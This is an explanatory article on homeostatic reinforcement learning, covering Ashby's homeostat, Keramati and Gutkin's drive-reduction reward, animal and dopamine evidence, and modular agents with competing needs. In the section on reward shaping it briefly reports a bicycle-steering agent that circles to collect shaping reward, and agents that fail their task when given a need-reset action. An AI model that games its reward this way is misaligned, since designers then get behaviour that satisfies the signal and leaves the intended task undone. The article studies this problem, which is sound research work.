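# Homeostasis and Need-Satisfaction as Drivers of Learning in Artificial Agents, and Their Limits in High-Level Cognition

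## Needs, set points and learning from reward

A homeostatic agent is a computer program or robot that learns to keep internal variables, such as its battery charge or motor temperature, near preferred values. When a variable drifts from its preferred value, the agent has a need. An action that brings the variable back earns a reward, and the agent becomes more likely to take that action again. The design combines homeostasis, which physiologists use to explain how bodies stay alive, with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. Researchers have built such agents as simulated animals and robots, and around language models. Some also compute signals, loosely modelled on emotions, from the state of their needs.

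Hunger and temperature can be modelled well as needs with set points. It is much less clear whether the same mechanism could get an agent to prove a theorem, and the answer depends on how the mechanism works.

### From the thermostat to the homeostat

A thermostat is about the simplest device with a preferred value. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a gas-fired one in *Design for a Brain* (1952), a book on how a machine might adapt itself as a brain does. As the temperature rises, a capsule swells and moves a lever that reduces the gas to the flame. As the temperature falls, the capsule shrinks and the gas increases again. Engineers call this negative feedback, in which a deviation causes changes that counteract it. Ktesibios of Alexandria used it in the second century BCE to steady the flow of a water clock with a float and a valve (Bechtel and Bich, 2024, *Rediscovering Bernard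 and Cannon*).

Write H for the current value of the variable and H\* for its preferred value, the set point. In that notation, a law that the physiologist Hammel proposed in 1965 for body temperature reads:

R − R₀ = a(H − H\*)

Here R is the rate at which the body produces heat, R₀ is the basal rate, and a is a constant that sets how strongly the body responds. If a is negative, a body below its set point produces extra heat in proportion to the deviation. If a is positive, the response increases the deviation. The same thing happens in a thermostat if one part is connected backwards, so that the capsule opens the gas as it swells. Any slight warming then causes more warming, and the temperature keeps rising. Ashby estimated that a thermostat assembled at random would have an even chance of being stable, and that the chance falls as the number of interacting parts grows.

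Bodies have many such loops. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word homeostasis for their joint effect in 1926 and defined it more fully in 1929. Cannon wrote of ranges, though textbooks often reduce the idea to negative feedback around a fixed value. Bechtel and Bich quote figures for human body temperature, which normally varies between 36.3 and 37.3 °C over a day. A person may survive a fall to 24 °C but cannot be active at that temperature, and at 42 or 43 °C proteins in the nerve cells begin to coagulate. Homeostasis therefore means keeping internal variables within the range a system needs to function. Most artificial agents use a cruder version with a single set point for each variable, largely because this makes the arithmetic easy.

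Several mechanisms usually regulate one variable. When blood glucose drops below about 70 milligrams per decilitre, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. Appetite also rises, but it can restore glucose only if the animal finds food. Ashby saw no break between mechanisms that act inside the body and those that act through the environment. A thirsty fish regulates its water just by swallowing, while a thirsty antelope does so by finding its way to a river.

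Unlike Cannon's inborn reflexes, the antelope's route to the river has to be learned. Similarly, a kitten meeting its first open fire may paw at it or walk into it, whereas an experienced cat settles where its skin is comfortably warm and moves when the fire flares. The cat has acquired a feedback loop that it did not have at birth. Ashby wanted to know how a machine could acquire such a loop without anyone wiring it in.

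Ashby completed the homeostat in 1948. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit put out a current in proportion to how far its magnet had swung from the centre, and this current pushed on the magnets of the other three units. Each connection had a direction and a strength, and these settings determined whether all four magnets settled at the centre and resisted any nudge or swung away faster and faster. If a magnet passed about 45 degrees, a relay closed and a stepping switch gave that unit new settings, taken from a published table of random numbers. Four switches with 25 positions each gave 390,625 combinations. The switch kept stepping, once every two or three seconds, until the magnets came back to the centre. After that nothing triggered it, so the machine kept its settings.

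The homeostat worked on a small scale. When Ashby reversed a connection by hand to make one unit unstable, the first new setting happened to restore stability. After a second reversal, the machine went through three settings that failed before reaching a fourth that worked. Ashby also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which nobody had anticipated when the machine was built. The homeostat found settings that were stable with the fibre in place, but became unstable when the fibre was removed. An ordinary autopilot wired backwards to an aeroplane's ailerons would keep making the roll worse, whereas a homeostat would eventually find the right connection by chance, if the aeroplane did not crash first.

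*Design for a Brain* describes three defects of the homeostat. It had no partial success, because each setting either failed completely or worked completely. It had no memory, so adapting to a second environment erased its adaptation to the first. The worst defect was the time it needed. Suppose a random setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in any one environment, and the machine takes a second on average to find a stable setting for one environment. Finding a setting that suits three environments at once then takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries. To find a feedback loop, blind search therefore needs something that preserves partial progress. Ashby's solution was to let parts of the system settle separately and keep what they had gained. If a thousand variables each have an even chance of settling in any second, waiting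 for all of them to settle at the same moment takes about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries, but letting them settle one after another takes less than an hour.

### Hull's drives, and regulation in advance

Nine years before Ashby's book, the American psychologist Clark Hull had published a theory of learning in which success does change later behavior. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), Hull argued that a bodily need produces a drive, which stirs the animal into activity, and that any response closely followed by a reduction of the need becomes more likely in the same situation. In his theory, the tendency to act also depended on habit strength multiplied by drive, which is why a well-trained rat that has just eaten barely touches the lever.

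An experiment by the psychologist O. H. Mowrer, retold by Ashby, shows how the two accounts differ. Mowrer put a rat in a box with an electrified floor and a pedal that switched off the current. At first the rat jumped, squealed and bit the grill, and eventually it hit the pedal. After about ten trials it usually went straight to the pedal. Ashby treated the rat as a homeostat whose random changes stop once the shocks stop. On Hull's theory, each escape from the shocks strengthens the habit of pressing the pedal. Hull's theory fits the ten trials better, because a bare homeostat would have had nothing left to learn after the first setting that worked.

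Hull's terms are still used, with slightly more precise meanings. A need is now the deviation of one internal variable from its set point. The drive, written d(H), is a single number that measures how far the internal state, meaning all the variables together, is from its set point.

The theory could not easily explain behaviour that meets no obvious need. Hull's school allowed for secondary drives, such as the pursuit of money, which people learn because money has been associated with food and shelter. But people who are fed, warm and rested also ride roller coasters, and later experiments on curiosity in animals strengthened this objection.

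A second limitation is timing. A thermostat responds to a deviation that already exists, while living things often act sooner. In 1988 Sterling and Eyer introduced the word allostasis for regulation in advance, either by acting before a predicted deviation or by moving the set point. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a simulated animal that hears a bell shortly before each spell of cold. Early in training, its temperature drops every time. Later it starts to shiver at the bell, which raises its temperature slightly before the cold arrives and offsets the fall. Sterling and Eyer meant allostasis to replace homeostasis, but Bechtel and Bich reply that Cannon's original idea was broad enough to include it. For anyone building a machine, the label matters less than the need for a way to predict deviations, which a plain thermostat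 lacks.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning supplies that part. For example, a robot starts in a hall with a doorway, and a charger is beyond the doorway. The robot's position is its state, and in each state it can take one of two actions, moving forward or moving back. Reaching the charger gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other move gives 0.

The robot has to learn that the doorway is a good place to be, although it gets no reward there. It does so by estimating a value for each state, which is the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ at 0.9, a robot that heads straight for the charger should give the doorway a value of 1, because the reward is one move away, and the hall a value of 0.9. A spot ten moves from the charger is worth about 0.39.

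At the start the robot knows none of this, so all its estimates are 0. After each move from a state s to a state s′ it computes a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The error is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value the robot had given the old state. A positive error means the outcome was better than the robot expected. The robot then adds a fraction of the error, such as half, to its old estimate.

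On the first run, the move from hall to doorway produces no error, since both values are 0. The move to the charger produces an error of 1, and the doorway's value rises to 0.5. On the second run, because the doorway now has a value, the move from the hall produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the hall's value rises to about 0.23. Over further runs, the doorway's value approaches 1 and the hall's approaches 0.9. The robot chooses moves that lead to higher values, with an occasional random move in case it has missed something better. This procedure provides the gradual improvement and the record of what had worked that the homeostat lacked.

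The calculation does not depend on why the charger has a reward of 1. If the reward were −1, the same robot would learn, just as efficiently, to stay away from its only source of power. With the reward at 1, the robot gets the same reward for docking whether its battery is full or empty. As Yoshida and colleagues point out, standard theory leaves the choice of reward to the designer, who fixes it before learning begins. Theories of homeostatic control have roughly the opposite gap. They specify what an organism should do about its needs, but give no general account of how it learns which things would meet them.

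Homeostatic reinforcement learning combines the two ideas by making the reward equal to the reduction in drive. A robot is then rewarded for docking when its battery is low but not when it is full, without anyone adjusting the reward by hand. An engineer must still decide which variables the robot regulates and where their set points lie, which natural selection determined in animals.

### Two meanings of "self-supervised", and the question of thought

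People sometimes call such agents self-supervised, a term with two meanings. In machine learning, it usually means hiding part of the data and training a model to predict it from the rest. For example, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text, which requires no human labels because the text contains the answer. More loosely, the term covers learning from any signal that the agent computes itself, without labels or rewards from outside. A fall in drive is such a signal, but it involves no hidden data. From here on, "self-supervised" has only the machine-learning meaning, and "self-generated signal" refers to any signal in the wider class.

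High-level cognition means planning, reasoning, language, and forming and pursuing abstract goals, which are not tied to any bodily variable. Some early writers expected homeostasis to explain it too. *Homeostasis as an explanatory principle in psychology*, a *Psychological Review* paper from the early 1940s (abstract reprinted on the website Curious About Behaviour), proposed extending Cannon's term to the mind, including reasoning and people's level of aspiration. Ashby similarly applied the idea to the comforts of civilised life, noting that a roof keeps the skin dry and that a car's springs and brakes limit the stress on its passengers' bones. But Ashby also asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was therefore better adapted than him, admitted that the question had no easy answer, and fell back on the claim that the theory dealt mainly with simpler creatures.

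Archimedes is an awkward case because a learning agent needs a variable it can measure and a set point to compare it with. Money can be measured, and Yoshida and colleagues cite a proposal that people's financial goals act as set points. A half-finished proof offers no comparable measure of progress, and its author often cannot tell whether it is one line from the end or leads nowhere. It is unclear whether a mechanism built for hunger and temperature extends to this kind of thinking, or whether someone must first supply the hard part, a measure of how far away the goal is.

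## How a change in need becomes a reward

To reward an agent for reducing its drive, a designer needs a formula that combines several needs into one number. Keramati and Gutkin proposed one in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), as part of a theory of how animals learn, and worked out its consequences in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). Designers of artificial agents have since used it.

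### From several needs to one number

With several variables, H is a list of values, h₁, h₂ and so on, and H\* is the list of their set points. Keramati and Gutkin define the drive as:

d(H) = ( |h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

To compute it, take the size of each need, raise it to the power n, add up the results and take the m-th root of the total. With n and m both equal to 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance, also called Euclidean distance. If an outcome such as a meal changes the internal state from H to H + K, its reward is the fall in drive:

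r = d(H) − d(H + K)

Suppose an agent regulates its stores of food and water, each with a set point of 10, and uses Euclidean distance. A meal adds 3 to the food store and leaves the water store alone. An agent at (4, 8) is 6 short of food and 2 short of water, so its drive is √(6² + 2²), or about 6.32. The meal takes it to (7, 8), where the drive is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.61. The meal therefore earns about 2.72. The same meal earns different amounts in other internal states:

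| Food and water before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 8) | 6.325 | 3.606 | 2.719 |
| (6, 8) | 4.472 | 2.236 | 2.236 |
| (4, 2) | 10.000 | 8.544 | 1.456 |
| (9, 8) | 2.236 | 2.828 | −0.592 |

The agent at (6, 8) is less hungry than the one at (4, 8), so the meal earns it a smaller reward. The agent at (4, 2) is just as hungry as the one at (4, 8), but it is also very thirsty. Thirst makes up most of its distance from the set point, so the meal shortens that distance only a little, and the reward falls to about 1.46. At (9, 8) the meal pushes the food store past the set point to 12, leaving it further away than before. The reward is about −0.59, so the agent learns not to eat the meal. Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, describe a similar reversal in animals, for which salt is a reward when they are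 short of sodium and a punishment when they are not.

The reward also depends on portion size. For the agent at (4, 8), the best portion is 6, which fills the food store exactly and earns about 4.32. A portion of 9 overshoots by 3 and earns about 2.72, the same as a portion of 3. Several earlier models multiplied the amount of food by the level of hunger, so a bigger portion always earned more. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that experimenters could tell the two kinds of model apart by checking whether the value an animal places on a portion eventually falls as the portion grows.

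The learning procedure is the same as in the example of the robot and its charger, except that the agent's state must now include internal variables such as battery level. A robot with 20 positions and 10 battery levels has 200 combinations to learn about. Adding 10 levels of motor temperature makes 2,000. Keramati and Gutkin admitted in 2011 that this growth makes learning almost impossible in practice, unless the learner can generalise from one combination to another.

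A sudden change in need causes another problem for an agent that stores only a value for each action. If it learned to press a lever while hungry, it will keep pressing when full until new experience lowers the value. An agent that also stores what the lever delivers can recalculate the reward from its new internal state and stop at once. Animals show both patterns. Their habits adjust slowly, but their learned responses to a cue can change immediately, even if they have never experienced the outcome in their current state of need.

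### Exponents and caution

Plain distance has a weakness that the two-need example doesn't show. When there is only one need, plain distance is the size of the shortfall, so each unit of food earns one unit of reward however hungry the agent is. If the water store in the example had been full, the meal would have earned exactly 3 whether the food level was 4 or 6.

Such an agent is also indifferent to risk. If it is 6 units short and can choose between a certain 2 units of food and a coin toss for 4 units or nothing, both options give an average reward of 2. If n is 4 and m is 2, however, the drive for a single need is the square of the shortfall, so it starts at 36. The certain 2 units bring it down to 16, a reward of 20. Winning the toss brings it down to 4, a reward of 32, and losing gives no reward, so the toss is worth 16 on average. The agent now prefers the certain option, which economists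 call risk aversion, because the first units of food reduce the drive more than later ones do.

For a single need, the drive is the shortfall raised to the power n/m, so risk aversion requires n to be larger than m. For an unrelated need to reduce the reward, m must be larger than 1, because taking the root makes a given improvement count for less when the total is already large. Keramati and Gutkin therefore give the condition n > m > 1 for internal states below the set point. Other papers state the condition differently. The 2011 paper has m > n > 2, which under its own formula would make an agent with one need prefer the coin toss. Yoshida and colleagues use m for the inner power, so their m > n > 1 is equivalent to n > m > 1 here.

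Plain distance does produce a little caution when a second need is unmet. At (4, 8), a guaranteed 2 units of food earns a reward of about 1.85, while the coin toss averages about 1.75. Plain distance also produces caution around the set point, where a surplus and a shortfall both raise the drive. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could stay in either of two compartments with the same average energy supply, one more variable than the other, and it learned to prefer the steadier one. The agent started at its set point, so plain distance would probably have given the same result.

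Animal evidence supports most of these effects. Rats that must press a lever more and more times for each food pellet keep going longer if they are hungrier or the pellets are bigger. Hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. But these facts were already known, and the condition on n and m is meant to reproduce them. In the reports published with Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper, one referee objected that adjustable exponents undermine any claim about what an animal ought to do. Another suspected that the numerical results came from tuning and asked whether anything could falsify the theory.

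The authors responded by adding five predictions. In one, a lever that has been delivering 1 gram of food per press starts to deliver an eighth of a gram. The animal still expects a full gram, so it waits for its usual interval, and the first press then leaves it well short of its set point. It should then press in a short burst before settling to a new rate. A thermostat-like model, which acts only when the variable falls below a threshold, predicts a higher steady rate with no burst.

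### Why maximising reward minimises deviation

The central result of the theory is a proof that an agent which collects as much of this reward as possible also keeps its internal state as close as possible to the set point. Take a path that begins with drive d₀, passes through drives d₁, d₂ and so on, and ends at the set point, where the drive is 0. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total discounted reward is:

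R = (d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + γ²(d₂ − d₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. For example, d₁ appears once with a minus sign and once multiplied by γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)d₁. Collecting the terms gives:

R = d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

The second bracket is the discounted deviation, the sum of all later drives with more distant ones weighted less. Because the agent cannot change d₀ and 1 − γ is positive, the path with the most reward is the one with the least discounted deviation.

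For example, when γ is 0.9 and the drive starts at 10, a path from 10 to 4 to 0 earns a total discounted reward of 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.6. A path from 10 up to 14 and then to 0 earns −4 + 0.9 × 14 = 8.6. The path with less deviation earns more.

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the term containing the deviation disappears. The total reward is then exactly 10 for both paths and for every other path from that starting point to the set point, even one that brings the animal close to death. An undiscounted agent can always make up for a loss later, so it gains nothing by reducing its needs sooner. An agent that discounts prefers to reduce its needs early and to put off anything that increases them.

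The result is similar in continuous time. Laurencon and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, show that the total reward equals the starting drive plus ln(γ) times the discounted deviation. Because ln(γ) is negative when γ is below 1, more deviation again means less reward.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, derives the identity for a path of any length T, including one that stops before the set point. Compared with the formula above, this identity subtracts a further γᵀ times the final drive from the reward. Over short runs, maximising reward can therefore differ from minimising deviation. With γ at 0.9 and two steps to go, an agent earns more by passing through a drive of 5 and ending at 1 than by passing through 0 and ending at 2, although the second path has far less deviation. The extra term shrinks towards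 zero as the run gets longer, provided the drive stays bounded. The identity also implies that no sequence of actions can earn more in total than the drive the agent started with.

The same algebra connects the theory to reward shaping, in which engineers add rewards along the way to speed up learning. Careless shaping can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for steering away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward whenever it headed towards the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Each state s has a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the added reward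 for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The potentials can take any values.

Now let the potential be minus the drive. The safe extra reward becomes d(H) − γd(H′), where H′ is the internal state after the move, and the homeostatic reward splits into two parts:

d(H) − d(H′) = [d(H) − γd(H′)] − (1 − γ)d(H′)

The part in square brackets is a shaping term, which has no effect on which policy is best. The rest is a penalty proportional to the drive after each move, and this drive is what the agent is supposed to keep small. At γ = 1 the penalty vanishes and only the shaping term remains, so the reward favors no policy over another.

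A designer could in principle use the penalty alone and get the same best policy. The shaping part should make that policy easier to find, because the agent learns straight away whether a move helped. Yoshida et al. (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several definitions of homeostatic reward and found that the change in drive performed best.

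The proof holds because of how Keramati and Gutkin define drive, as one of their paper's referees pointed out. It doesn't depend on the shape of d or the meaning of the variables, and it would work equally well if d were the distance from a savings target. It therefore cannot show that animals compute reward this way, or that a designer has chosen variables worth regulating.

Another referee doubted that the proof explains why animals discount the future. An animal whose temperature reaches 45 °C dies, so it never has the chance to compare a path through 45 °C with a safer one. The referee thought uncertainty about the future was a more plausible reason for discounting. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation.

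They also used a simulation to show that an agent can learn to avoid extreme states without visiting them. The agent started 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge and moved one unit up or down on each trial. A long run of steps away from the set point is unlikely by chance, and each such step made the agent less likely to repeat it. Over a million trials, it stayed within 40 units of the set point. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. Whether such an agent would survive depends on its fatal limit, and a limit of 35 units would have killed some of them.

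Finally, the theorem describes the best policy, which a learning algorithm may fail to find. Metoyer trained agents in a small grid world to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They could receive up to 1 for reaching the goal, plus a homeostatic reward from three artificial needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. The starting drive was 0.75, so the homeostatic reward could never total more than that. On every layout Metoyer sampled, some route to the goal gave a total reward above 0.75, so a perfect agent would always go there. Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. A perfect agent would use it once or twice and still reach the goal. But agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, they learned it in every run.

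### Shivering before the cold

The simulated animal that learned to shiver at a bell seems to contradict the theory, because shivering at a normal temperature creates a deviation where there was none. The 2011 paper explains why it pays. Suppose that the cold will lower body temperature by 4 degrees, and that on hearing the bell the animal can shiver enough to raise its temperature by k degrees. Its temperature is then k above normal before the cold arrives and 4 − k below normal afterwards, and then it recovers. The animal starts and ends at its set point, so the formula for R gives the value of shivering as:

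V = −(1 − γ)[d(k) + γd(4 − k)]

With the squared drive and γ at 0.9, doing nothing is worth −1.44. Warming by 2 degrees is worth −0.76, because squaring penalizes one large deviation more than two moderate ones. Warming by the full 4 degrees is worth −1.6, which is worse than doing nothing. Keramati and Gutkin prove that when γ is close to 1, the best response is half the expected drop. When γ is exactly 1, every option is worth zero, so the animal has no reason to prepare.

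This result also depends on the exponents. With plain distance and a single need, doing nothing is worth −0.36 and warming up by 2 degrees is worth −0.38. Two deviations of 2 degrees are then as bad as one of 4, and the agent prefers to deviate later. Anticipation in this example therefore requires n > m, the same condition as risk aversion.

Keramati and Gutkin based the simulation in their 2014 paper on an experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature, and the experimenters injected each rat with it daily after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The cue had come to trigger a warming response that offset the drug's cooling effect.

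In the simulation, an agent meets the cue and chooses between the warming response and doing nothing. The alcohol follows an hour later in either case. The value of each choice is the discounted sum of the changes in drive over the next 24 hours. Both choices bring punishment overall, but the warming response brings less, so the agent comes to choose it more often. Averaged over 500 agents, the fall in temperature shrinks from trial to trial, and leaving out the alcohol produces the same overshoot as in the rats. The agent is given a suitable warming response, however, and only has to learn when to use it.

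Unlike accounts in which cues only trigger protective reflexes, the theory predicts that an animal can learn any action that prevents a deviation, such as pressing a lever for heat when it hears a signal for cold. Models that multiply a learned value by the animal's present need cannot easily explain this learning, because the animal is not yet cold when it hears the signal, so its need is zero.

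### Saccharin, and water that bypasses the mouth

Animals will work for saccharin, a sweetener that has no calories and so reduces no need. Opponents of Hull's theory used such cases to argue that taste, not the relief of a need, makes food rewarding. Feeding experiments supported them. According to Keramati and Gutkin, food delivered into a vein, and in some cases into the stomach, is not rewarding, although it meets the need as well as a meal does. Timing is another problem for the theory, because digestion can take hours and an animal learns best when the reward follows the action immediately.

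In 1969, McFarland separated drinking's effect as a reward from its effect on thirst. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water in the mouth. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water, to the mouth in one group and through a tube into the stomach in the other. Animals in the first group soon switched to the yellow key and pecked it more and more, then slowed down as they had enough. Animals in the second group never switched to it, even though it delivered as much water. In a related test, McFarland varied how much of the water each group received by mouth and how much by tube. All the groups stopped responding after the same total amount of water.

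Keramati and Gutkin reply that taste serves as a prediction. From the taste of an outcome, the animal estimates its effect on the internal state. Write this estimate as K̂, to distinguish it from the true effect K. The reward depends on the estimate:

r = d(H) − d(H + K̂)

The internal state itself still changes by K, but the reward depends on an estimate of that change, so an animal can learn from a mouthful of food long before digesting it. Saccharin is rewarding because its sweetness leads the animal to overestimate the change. Water in the stomach is not rewarding, because without a taste the estimate is zero.

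With this change, simulated agents behave much like McFarland's animals. In the group that drinks by mouth, pecking increases as the agent learns what the yellow key delivers, then decreases as its water store approaches the set point. Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts only for the increase, and a thermostat-like model only for the decrease. When half of the water goes straight to the stomach, the agent learns to expect half as much from each peck, so it pecks more slowly but takes in the same total. The modellers therefore predict that animals will reach satiety sooner when more of the water goes through the mouth, which experimenters could test. The stomach result is weaker support because the modellers themselves set the estimate for untasted water to zero.

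The equivalence proof then holds only if the estimates are right on average, and an agent that consistently overestimates will maximise its reward while harming itself. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating with a related error, a fixed bonus T added to the reward for very tasty food. With the squared drive, this is equivalent to raising the set point by T/(2K), so a bonus of 8 on a meal of size 2 makes the agent behave as if its set point were 2 units higher. In simulations, agents given ordinary food settled at the set point, while agents given equally nutritious tasty food settled above it. Someone who watched only what the agent ate could not tell whether it had a bonus for taste or a higher set point.

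Treating taste as a prediction plausibly answers the saccharin objection, but it could also explain any appetite for a useless food as a mistaken estimate. The theory is testable only if it specifies how the estimates change with experience.

### What dopamine recordings add

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) supplied such a rule and compared it with recordings from rats. Dopamine is a chemical messenger, and many neuroscientists think brief bursts of it carry the prediction error of reinforcement learning. If so, and if reward is a reduction in drive, the bursts should depend on the animal's needs.

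Salt provides a good test of whether reward depends on a substance's effect on the body or on its taste. Rats normally avoid strong salt solutions but drink them eagerly when short of sodium. Lithium chloride tastes like ordinary salt (sodium chloride) but does not relieve the shortage. Potassium chloride does not relieve it either, and it tastes different. A theory based only on true effects therefore predicts that sodium-deprived rats will treat lithium chloride like potassium chloride, while a theory based on taste predicts that they will treat it like sodium chloride.

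In the model, an agent that lacks sodium chooses every 15 seconds whether to drink one of two solutions or nothing. The effect it expects from the taste of sodium, K̂, starts above zero. After each drink, K̂ moves towards the true effect, K, by a fraction of the error K − K̂. Each drink also carries a small penalty. Duriez and colleagues adjusted the model until agents choosing between potassium and sodium drank about 0.1 of their total volume as potassium, as real rats do. The agents then drank lithium and sodium about equally, as Fortin and Roitman had found in rats.

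The model's prediction errors also resembled the dopamine recordings. In rats short of sodium, the taste of sodium or lithium produced a clear rise in dopamine, and the taste of potassium did not. Over ten doses of sodium, the rise was smaller for the last five than for the first five, and the model's prediction error shrank in the same way as the need was met. The model had been fitted to drinking behaviour, so the dopamine data were a partly independent test, though a limited one. The recordings came from only five or six rats per comparison, so the lack of a significant difference between model and data is weak evidence that they agree. The model also assumes that sodium and lithium share one taste estimate, so their similar effects are partly built in, and it includes only one need.

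The learning rule also predicts that when both sodium and lithium are available, the estimated value of their shared taste will settle at about half the true value of sodium, because only about half of the drinks help. Rats that can get only lithium should drink it at first and then stop. A similar rule applied to saccharin would predict that its appeal fades in animals that get no calories with it. Duriez and colleagues cite a study of mice in which a taste evoked dopamine only after the animals had learned that it came with nutrition.

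Other recordings confirm that dopamine responses depend on need. In *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning*, water caused a fast rise in dopamine in thirsty mice and a much smaller one in mice that had drunk enough. The speed of the response suggests a short route from the tongue, as the theory requires, although facial or body movements may have contributed to the signal. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* extends the finding to cues that predict rewards. These results fit the theory, but also fit a simpler rule in which the reward is the amount of food or water multiplied by the need for it.

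Animals can learn from water's effects on the body as well as from its taste. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, separated the effects of fluid in the mouth from its later effects on the body, and found that rehydration after drinking was enough by itself to produce strong learning. The learning depended on dopamine neurons in the midbrain, many of which became more active as the body rehydrated. The simulation of McFarland's experiment is therefore too simple, because it permanently sets the estimate for untasted water to zero.

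An estimate learned from the body's later response fits these findings better, and Yoshida and colleagues suggest the findings may be key evidence for this part of the theory. But in the model by Duriez and colleagues, the true effect of a drink is known within the same 15-second trial. A real animal absorbs the water more slowly and may have tasted several other things in the meantime, so it still has to work out which one helped.

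## Competing needs, deep networks and robots

An agent with several needs can rarely meet them all at once. A robot with a low battery and a hot motor has to choose between walking to the charger and standing still to cool down. Homeostatic reinforcement learning resolves such conflicts by combining all the needs into one number, the drive. The agent then takes the action with the highest value.

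Suppose an agent is 6 units short of food and 2 short of water, and its drive is the sum of the squared shortfalls. One unit of food lowers the drive from 40 to 29 and gives a reward of 11, while one unit of water lowers it from 40 to 37 and gives a reward of 3. If both are equally near and the agent can have only one, it should take the food. But with a discount factor of 0.9, each extra move reduces the value of the food by a tenth. The food is still worth slightly more when it is 12 moves further away than the water, but at 13 moves the water is the better choice.

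The choice also depends on the units of measurement. If the designer records water in half-units, the shortfall of 2 becomes 4, and the same drink lowers it to 2. The drink now earns 16 − 4 = 12, more than the food. Nothing in the agent's body has changed, so the designer is in effect setting the agent's priorities by picking a scale for each variable.

### Priority weights

Some designers set the priorities among needs explicitly. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, describe a scheme that Konidaris and Barto published in 2006. Each need has a level from 0 (totally dissatisfied) to 1 (satiated), and the reward is a weighted sum of these levels. The weights change over time and are larger for resources that are hard to reach. If food is plentiful and water is rare, water might have a weight of 2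 and food a weight of 1. Raising the level for water by 0.3 then adds 0.6 to the reward, while the same increase for food adds 0.3, so the agent drinks when it gets the chance.

Laurencon and colleagues left such weights out of their own agent, partly to keep the mathematics simple. They also argue that an agent which explores its surroundings will learn how plentiful each resource is and adjust its behaviour. A later version of their work, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, adds the objection that animals work out their priorities without being given them. This objection seems too strong, because an agent could estimate from its own experience how hard each resource is to reach. The argument from exploration is better, because an agent that looks far enough ahead will already value a rare water source if it expects to be thirsty later, and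 a scarcity weight would then count the scarcity twice.

### One learner or one for each need

A designer can give each need its own learner and combine the learners' estimates when the agent acts, instead of adding up the needs and having the agent learn from the total. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs in a simple grid world.

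The grid had four resources, centred on the corners of a square ten cells wide, and the agent had one internal variable for each. The agent started in the middle with every variable at 0.5 and every set point at 5. Each move used up 0.004 of each variable and added whatever the new cell contained. The agent's inputs were its four internal variables and the resource levels in the nine cells around it, so at the start it could detect almost none of the resources. It had 30,000 moves to learn, all in one continuous life.

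The single learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the agent's inputs. Its reward was the reduction in a drive that covered all four variables. The modular agent had four smaller networks, with about as many adjustable parameters in total as the single network. All four received the same inputs, but each learned from changes in only one variable. To choose a move, the program added the four networks' values for each direction and took the direction with the highest total.

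Reinforcement learners usually begin with a period of random moves. Dulberg and colleagues varied this period from a single move to 10,000. The single learner improved as the period got longer. The modular agent did about equally well whatever the length, and with one move of exploration it matched or beat the best single learners. The researchers attribute this to the needs taking turns controlling the agent. When hunger takes the agent to the food, the network for water gains experience of a place it would not have chosen, so the agent explores for one need while using what it has learned about another.

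The second experiment tested adaptation. Halfway through the run, the researchers fixed one variable at 20, a value the networks had never encountered. The other three variables stayed near their set points in the modular agent, but in the single learner they deviated and showed no clear recovery over the remaining 15,000 moves.

The reward formulas may explain part of that difference. With the exponents in the study, a single variable's drive is its squared deviation, but the joint drive is the square root of the sum of fourth powers. If every other variable is at its set point, moving one variable from 2 units short to 1 unit short earns a reward of 3 in either design. If another variable is stuck 15 units above its set point, the same improvement still earns 3 in the modular agent but only about 0.03 in the single learner. This is an extreme case of an unrelated need reducing a reward.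 A single network whose drive added the squared deviations would have kept its full reward and might have coped much better.

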